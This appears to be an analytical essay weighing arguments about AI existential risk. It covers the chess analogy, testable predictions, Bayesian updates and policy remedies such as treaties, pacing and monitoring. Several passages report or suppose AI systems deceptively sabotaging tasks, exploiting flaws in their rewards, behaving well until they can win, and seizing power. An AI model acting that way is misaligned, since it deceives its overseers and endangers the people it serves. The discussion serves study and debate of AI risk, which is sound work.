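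People also disagree about whether the theory changed to fit the evidence. On the podcast, Erdil recalled an old illustration in which an AI told to fill a cauldron destroys the world to become very slightly more certain that the cauldron is full. He and Barnett say that early writers expected it to be hard both to specify what people care about and to get an AI to pursue it. They think GPT-4 shows that developers have largely solved the first problem. Advocates usually answer that they never doubted an AI could understand human values. Barnett replies that his claim is about more than understanding, because the model also acts on what people want. The dispute is harder to settle because the early writers did not say in advance what a system would have to do to prove them wrong.

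Gyges goes further and infers that the believers' position doesn't depend on evidence. He cites two developments that he thinks should have changed it: developers have found it fairly easy to convey human values to a language model, and modern AI needs so much electricity that nobody could build a runaway system in a basement. He would worry more if, for example, AI became much more energy efficient. The point about electricity counts against stories in which one small team suddenly outpaces the world. But many advocates had already stopped relying on such a jump, so Gyges is wrong that the position never changed, even if Yudkowsky's confidence did not.

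### When missing evidence should count

During the podcast, Barnett said that advocates who say tests of present systems can't count against their theory shouldn't cite other tests of present systems in its favor. Erdil corrected him. If someone predicts that a large earthquake will strike San Francisco within a year, an earthquake in March would prove them right, but a quiet March would be only weak evidence that they were wrong.

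Erdil's correction is sound, but a quiet March still proves something. Suppose someone gives the theory of dangerous AI a 50% chance. If it is true, there is a 20% chance that clear warning signs will appear by a certain date, and if it is false, none will appear. If the date passes without any, the estimate should fall to about 44%:

(0.50 × 0.80) ÷ (0.50 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 1) ≈ 44%

The more impressed someone would have been by a warning sign, and the more likely they thought it was, the more its absence should reassure them. Erdil thought advocates wanted to count warning signs as evidence for their case without counting the absence of such signs as evidence against it. He asked listeners to imagine how much they would gloat if an experiment caught a model being deliberately and harmfully deceptive when nobody had trained it to be.

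The same rule applies to critics, and something close to Erdil's example has since happened. In 2026, Lynch and colleagues reported the secret sabotage by Gemini 3.1 Pro. They had searched for a scenario that would produce bad behavior, so their result is far from proof of the advocates' theory. But anyone who argued in 2025 that the lack of such results was evidence against the theory should now give that argument less weight.

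### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Yudkowsky and others often answer the complaint about missing details with an example from chess. An amateur playing a grandmaster can predict who will win but not which moves the grandmaster will make, since anyone who could predict those moves would play equally well. Advocates say we can likewise expect a superintelligence to defeat us even if we don't know how it would do so.

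The first half of this is certainly true. Chess players have ratings based on their past results, and a formula turns the difference between two ratings into an expected score, with a draw counting as half a win. Erdil puts a medium club player at about 1,200 and a world champion at about 2,800. The club player's expected score is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((2,800 − 1,200)/400)) = 1 ÷ 10,001 ≈ 0.01%

The chess example shows that a prediction with no stated mechanism can be nearly certain. But that confidence comes from three features of chess that the AI case only partly shares.

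The champion's rating summarizes games already played. AI systems have long records in tests of mathematics and programming, but a much shorter one in real conflicts with people. That shorter record includes the attack on Hugging Face, but no system has ever tried to take over a country.

Skill at chess is also weak evidence of other skills. In a discussion of *The bullseye framework*, an argument against AI doom on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant listed abilities that an AI might need for a takeover, including engineering, developing new technologies and running large organizations. Another replied that it would have to be close to the best at all of them, which is extremely unlikely for any human. Human careers are a poor guide, since developers can train one system on every subject at once. Still, Erdil thinks chess and mathematics are easier for machines than the ordinary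 competence that nearly everyone has. He noted that in early 2025 Anthropic's Claude needed about 72 hours to get out of one cave in a Pokémon game, even though it had learned how to play from countless guides. Agents have become much better since then, but the example shows why a rating in one skill can't be used as a rating in all of them.

Under the fixed rules of chess, both players start with the same pieces and neither can invent a new one. In a conflict with AI, people would start with nearly all the resources, including the power stations, and even a brilliant chess player can't checkmate an opponent using only a king. But a superintelligence might discover technologies that nobody else knows are possible, as Soares expects. Without fixed rules, the result is harder to predict, but this doesn't clearly favor people.

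Comparing a superintelligence to a chess player assumes a real contest, because a chess player has agreed to try to beat you. Erdil and Barnett complain that advocates treat different values as enough to cause a war, although scholars who study war rarely explain it that way. Countries with different aims usually bargain, because fighting is expensive. They go to war when they can't trust each other to keep an agreement, when they disagree about who would win, or when they refuse to compromise on something they regard as sacred. Barnett adds that the two sides might not be humans and AIs, since there could be factions among both.

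Attitudes to risk matter too. Suppose an AI safely controls 1% of the world's resources. It could fight for the rest, but if it lost, it would keep only a ten-thousandth of what it has. An AI that valued every unit of resources equally would fight if it had more than about a 1% chance of winning. Erdil suggests imagining one that cares about the logarithm of its resources, so that each tenfold increase is worth the same to it. Victory would be worth two such steps up and defeat four steps down, so it would fight only if

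2 × chance of winning > 4 × chance of losing

which requires a better than two-thirds chance of winning. These two AIs want the same thing and differ only in how they feel about risk.

Advocates can answer some of this by saying that a superintelligence almost certain to win would fight in either case. Bensinger and colleagues argue that bargaining stops when the stronger side gains more by taking everything. If someone grants that such a system exists and wants what people have, the chess example makes its victory easy to believe without a detailed plan, but the example gives no reason to grant either point.

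The chess analogy also doesn't show how to test the claim about superintelligence. A doubter can settle a prediction about chess by arranging a game. If the only real test of the advocates' prediction is a conflict that would be disastrous for humanity to lose, they need other predictions that could fail sooner.

### Predictions that could fail

A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book calls its central thesis unproven because the thesis depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could overthrow humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI. People can gather evidence on the first question now and watch the third unfold. Advocates have also made several claims that events could contradict or already have contradicted.

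| Prediction | What would count against it | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky: nanotechnology will destroy humanity "no later than 2010" | Humanity surviving 2010 | Wrong |
| Yudkowsky: AI will pass almost instantly from the level of a village idiot to Einstein's | Years spent in between | Wrong, according to Collier |
| Cohen and colleagues, among others: AI will learn to exploit flaws in its rewards | Capable systems that ignore such flaws | Supported by OpenAI's review of its training |
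| *AI 2027*: AI goes from expert programmer to superintelligence in under a year | Several years of expert AI programmers without superintelligence | Open |
| Kulveit and colleagues: governments that need their citizens less will respond to them less | Governments that stay responsive as AI replaces workers and soldiers | Open |
| Dung: AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 | People still in control after 2100 | Open |

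*AI 2027* is a scenario rather than a firm forecast, so its failure would mainly count against its picture of takeoff. Yudkowsky's failed prediction about nanotechnology is the most embarrassing one in the table. Shariatmadari, who reports it, adds that a "serial doom-monger" can still be right, and that everyone has a motive to disbelieve the bad news. The failure is a good reason to trust Yudkowsky's confidence less, but it gives little reason to doubt people who reached similar conclusions separately.

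Forecasts that give catastrophe a low probability are hard to refute even when they have a date. Suppose one person gives human extinction a 10% chance within ten years and another gives it 0.1%. The first is giving survival a 90% chance and the second 99.9%. Those chances differ by a factor of only 1.11, so humanity's survival would be only weak evidence of which person judged better.

A prediction can also come true without helping to settle the argument. The early success of AI was evidence against the view that it would never achieve much, but it did not favor advocates over optimists who expected equally powerful AI to be safe. Cheating in training has the same limitation, since Barnett and colleagues also accept that AI systems exploit their rewards. They count this among the most plausible future risks because it already happens.

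The most useful predictions would be about what happens before anyone loses control, where the two sides expect different results. Barnett and colleagues think training shapes an AI much as upbringing shapes a person. Someone raised where everyone considers lending money at interest immoral will very probably agree. On this view, good behavior trained into a model should continue to carry over to unfamiliar situations as models become more capable. Bensinger and colleagues think training gives developers little control over a system's goals, so they might expect more capable models to do well on familiar tests but increasingly badly elsewhere.

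Researchers could follow this over several generations of models, using situations that the developers had never seen. But Bensinger and colleagues also expect a clever system to behave well until it can win, so they could explain good results as easily as bad ones. The test would count only if they said beforehand how capable and well behaved a model would have to be for them to admit that their view of training was wrong.

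## Whether the rival accounts call for different remedies

Disagreement about pathways matters more when people choose what to do than when they estimate the total risk. Ana and Ben, the imaginary pair from the section on probability, both put the chance of catastrophe at 10%. Ana gives 8% to a sudden takeover and 2% to gradual disempowerment, and Ben does the reverse. Suppose a safety measure would halve the chance of a takeover and have no other effect:

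Ana: (8% ÷ 2) + 2% = 6%

Ben: (2% ÷ 2) + 8% = 9%

The measure is worth four times as much to Ana as to Ben, although they started from the same total. Sienicki and Sienicki argue more generally that blocking a step reduces the risk from the pathways that need it, and that people have to check the other pathways before claiming that the overall risk has fallen.

### What advocates propose

MIRI's researchers want governments to stop the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval. Anyone with more computing power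 than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. The halt might last for decades, but people could keep using existing AI.

The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, which Scher and colleagues dislike but consider necessary. They cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate it would fall a hundredfold in a little over four years:

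3^4.2 ≈ 100

By then, a run small enough to need no approval could produce an AI that takes 10²⁴ operations today.

Amodei wants to slow AI development instead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he cites the attack on Hugging Face and AI's growing role in building its successors. He proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company with the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for its rivals. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added proposals for legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He called stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable".

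The two plans reflect different views of what people can learn from weaker systems. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the dangers of models at that time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers today's models far more informative, and expects that even one or two extra years of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. Scher and colleagues accept that a pause of about five years might substantially reduce the risk, but they don't think anyone can count on it being enough. If a dangerous system would behave well until it could win, as their colleagues at MIRI expect, a few more years of studying weaker ones may not reveal the problem.

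They also differ on China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so they want the two countries to run the halt together and inspect each other. Amodei also hopes for an agreement, but TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes him as wanting to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible". He supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Fear of a takeover by any superintelligence is a strong reason to treat China as a partner, but people who also fear an authoritarian government with powerful AI have a reason to keep China behind, and it is hard to do both. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese newspaper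 Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI.

The usual remedies inside AI companies are alignment training and monitoring. In his January essay, which SiliconANGLE (2026) summarizes, Amodei recommends giving an AI written principles, monitoring it constantly, publishing what goes wrong and requiring other companies to be equally open. These measures fit his view that developers can find and correct a warped character in an AI.

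These remedies would do little about gradual disempowerment if people could lose influence while every AI worked as intended. Kulveit and colleagues would start by measuring the problem, for example by tracking AI's share of the economy separately from labor and capital, and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. They would also limit AI's ownership of assets and develop AI delegates that can represent people's interests while keeping up with other AI. They admit that the more a restriction costs, the more a company gains by evading it, and that nobody yet has a convincing picture of how a society could use highly capable AI and still leave people with real influence.

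Some economic proposals address only part of this problem. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) lists wage insurance, capital accounts and a larger safety net among Anthropic's suggestions. These could keep people out of poverty but would not give them a say in how society develops.

### When a remedy for one danger adds to another

Suppose a government allows only a few closely guarded companies to build advanced AI. This halves the chance of a takeover, but it makes everyone else more dependent on those companies and raises the chance of gradual disempowerment by half:

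Ana: 4% + 3% = 7%

Ben: 1% + 12% = 13%

Ana should support the policy and Ben should oppose it.

The same difficulty arises in deciding whether developers should publish their models for anyone to download. Ngo (2024) used biological weapons as his example in the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*. If the danger comes from terrorists, publishing a powerful model looks reckless. But Ngo said that states have probably built most of the worst biological weapons, and a state will have powerful AI whether or not anyone publishes it. Someone who worries mainly about states might therefore want more open models, because other people could use them for defense.

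The answer may also depend on the time frame. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) agrees that open models can spread power more fairly in the short term. But he thinks the long-term problem is that people will have too much destructive power, and that sharing it more widely would make this worse.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) rates four strategies against four dangers. (Peter Barnett of MIRI is not the Barnett who criticizes MIRI.) One of the dangers is "lock-in", a lasting bad arrangement such as a global dictatorship.

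| Strategy | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries build the means to halt AI development, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| The US government races to build advanced AI and control it worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Governments leave companies mostly alone | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

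Someone who fears terrorists would prefer the national project to leaving companies alone, but someone who fears war or dictatorship would not. Barnett and Scher, who made the ratings, favor a halt, so unsurprisingly a halt does best. Even they don't rate its risk of lock-in as low. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a system for tracking chips and researchers could help an authoritarian government, though they think an uncontrolled race carries a greater risk of this. The table has no column for gradual disempowerment, because Barnett and Scher define loss of control as AI disempowering people in pursuit of its own goals.

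### Nielsen's objection to alignment work

Michael Nielsen of the Astera Institute thinks that even alignment research can add to the danger. His argument in *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) starts from Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that there may be a cheap, easily made technology capable of ending humanity. Nobody knows of one, but superintelligence would speed up science so much that someone might find it. Nielsen thinks this danger exists "regardless of the alignment of single systems".

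Nielsen argues that alignment work makes AI more useful and easier to sell, so companies build more powerful AI sooner. In his 2023 notes, he compared it to the mechanism that controls when a nuclear bomb explodes, since nobody would build bombs that went off at random. He doubts that chatbots would have attracted much attention if they had behaved as badly as Tay, an earlier Microsoft chatbot that users could easily get to do terrible things. Christiano, who helped develop one of the main methods for making chatbots behave, has asked whether he should regret that work. Nielsen admires his willingness to ask, and thinks the work will considerably hasten superintelligence.

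The safeguards are also easy to remove. Nielsen cites research showing that a few hundred dollars was enough to make a published model far more helpful with dangerous biology. He would rather see more work on protective technology and on institutions that keep dangerous discoveries from spreading. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about relying on defense because they think biological weapons are much easier to make than to stop.

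Events in 2026 give Nielsen's argument some support, because an attack by badly behaved agents helped persuade Amodei that the industry should slow down. He would have had one less reason if the agents had behaved well. But the argument is weaker against research that companies can't easily sell, such as looking for signs that a model is deceiving its developers. It also leaves open how much difference one more alignment researcher makes now that the industry is growing fast. Nielsen calls the choice of whether to do alignment work a dilemma, because avoiding it could mean giving up the only chance of building safe systems, and he doesn't say that people should stop.

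### A company whose AI obeys it perfectly

Suppose one company solves alignment in the narrow sense. Its AI does what the company's leaders mean, hides nothing from them and never seeks power for itself. Other companies carry on as before.

Suppose there were five companies, each with an independent 4% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk was about 18%, and making one company safe reduces it to 15%:

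1 − 0.96⁵ ≈ 18%

1 − 0.96⁴ ≈ 15%

If the safe company's success attracts two new careless companies, the total risk rises to 22%, which is the result Nielsen fears. If the four remaining companies instead copy enough of the safe company's method to halve their own risks, and nobody new joins, the total risk falls to 8%. The effect of alignment work therefore depends on whether competitors copy the safety as well as the ability. Nielsen expects many won't copy the safety, either through incompetence or because they have other ideas about what "safe" means.

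The next table compares this case with one in which every company adopts the method completely.

| Account | Safe if one company succeeds? | Safe if every company succeeds? |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom; Bensinger and colleagues; Sable story | Only if it builds superintelligence first and can stop others from building a misaligned one | Yes, from an AI takeover |
| *AI 2027* | Only on the same condition | Yes, from an AI takeover, but a small group may rule |
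| Carlsmith; Amodei on AI's character | No, because other companies' AI may still seek power | Yes, from AI that seeks power on its own |
| Christiano, both accounts | No, because society also relies on other companies' AI | Mostly, since both accounts assume that alignment fails |
| Critch | No | Disputed: Christiano thinks aligned AI would warn its owners and protect them |
| Kulveit and colleagues | No | No, because institutions would still stop needing people |
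| Kasirzadeh | No | No, because people can misuse obedient AI |
| Nielsen | No | No, because some owners will want dangerous things |

Even where the table predicts no AI takeover, the people who command the AI could seize power. Scher and colleagues think between one and ten people might control an aligned superintelligence. If those people kept power permanently, that would be an existential catastrophe, even though no AI was misaligned.

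Ngo proposes looking for a "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AIs that tries to seize power illegitimately, instead of separating misuse from misalignment. He thinks outsiders usually don't need to know whether the humans or the AIs are in charge. This approach works well for detecting and resisting the group but less well for fixing the cause, since retraining an AI doesn't change the ambitions of the people who command it. It also doesn't cover gradual disempowerment.

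### Measures that help under most accounts

A measure that helps under every account is not necessarily the best choice. Someone who trusted Ana and Ben equally would give each danger 5%, for a total of 10%. Cutting both dangers by a quarter would lower that total to 7.5%, and so would halving the takeover risk alone. Broad measures do have one advantage, which is that people can support them without first settling which account is right.

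Monitoring is one remedy that serves more than one account. Ngo pointed out that a company needs much of the same equipment to watch for a user who asks for something dangerous and for an AI that attempts it unasked. Searching a model for a hidden trigger that an attacker planted is similar to searching for the conditions under which a deceptive model would change its behavior. Amodei's evaluators could also check how companies train their models, so they might find rewards for cheating before an incident reveals them. But evaluators inside AI companies are poorly placed to notice that a government has stopped depending on its citizens, which is why Kulveit and colleagues want statistics on society as a whole.

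Developing the ability to slow AI down has attracted unusually wide support. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for a slowdown. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Mowshowitz explains in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that people could therefore sign without agreeing on the dangers or on whether it was time to act.

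The signatories disagree about deliberate pacing. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thinks it could do more harm than good but signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Supporters also want a slowdown for different reasons. Amodei emphasizes research on the models, while Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke of giving society time to "harden" against new abilities, according to Gold's (2026) *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

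Extra time is useful only if people spend it on the right problem. Two more years of alignment research might prevent a takeover and still leave companies free to replace workers and managers with the AI they already have. Scher and colleagues partly allow for this by suggesting that leaders could keep a halt in place until they had also dealt with unemployment and the concentration of power. A slower pace would give legislatures more time to write rules on both, but also give companies that profit from AI more time to lobby against them.
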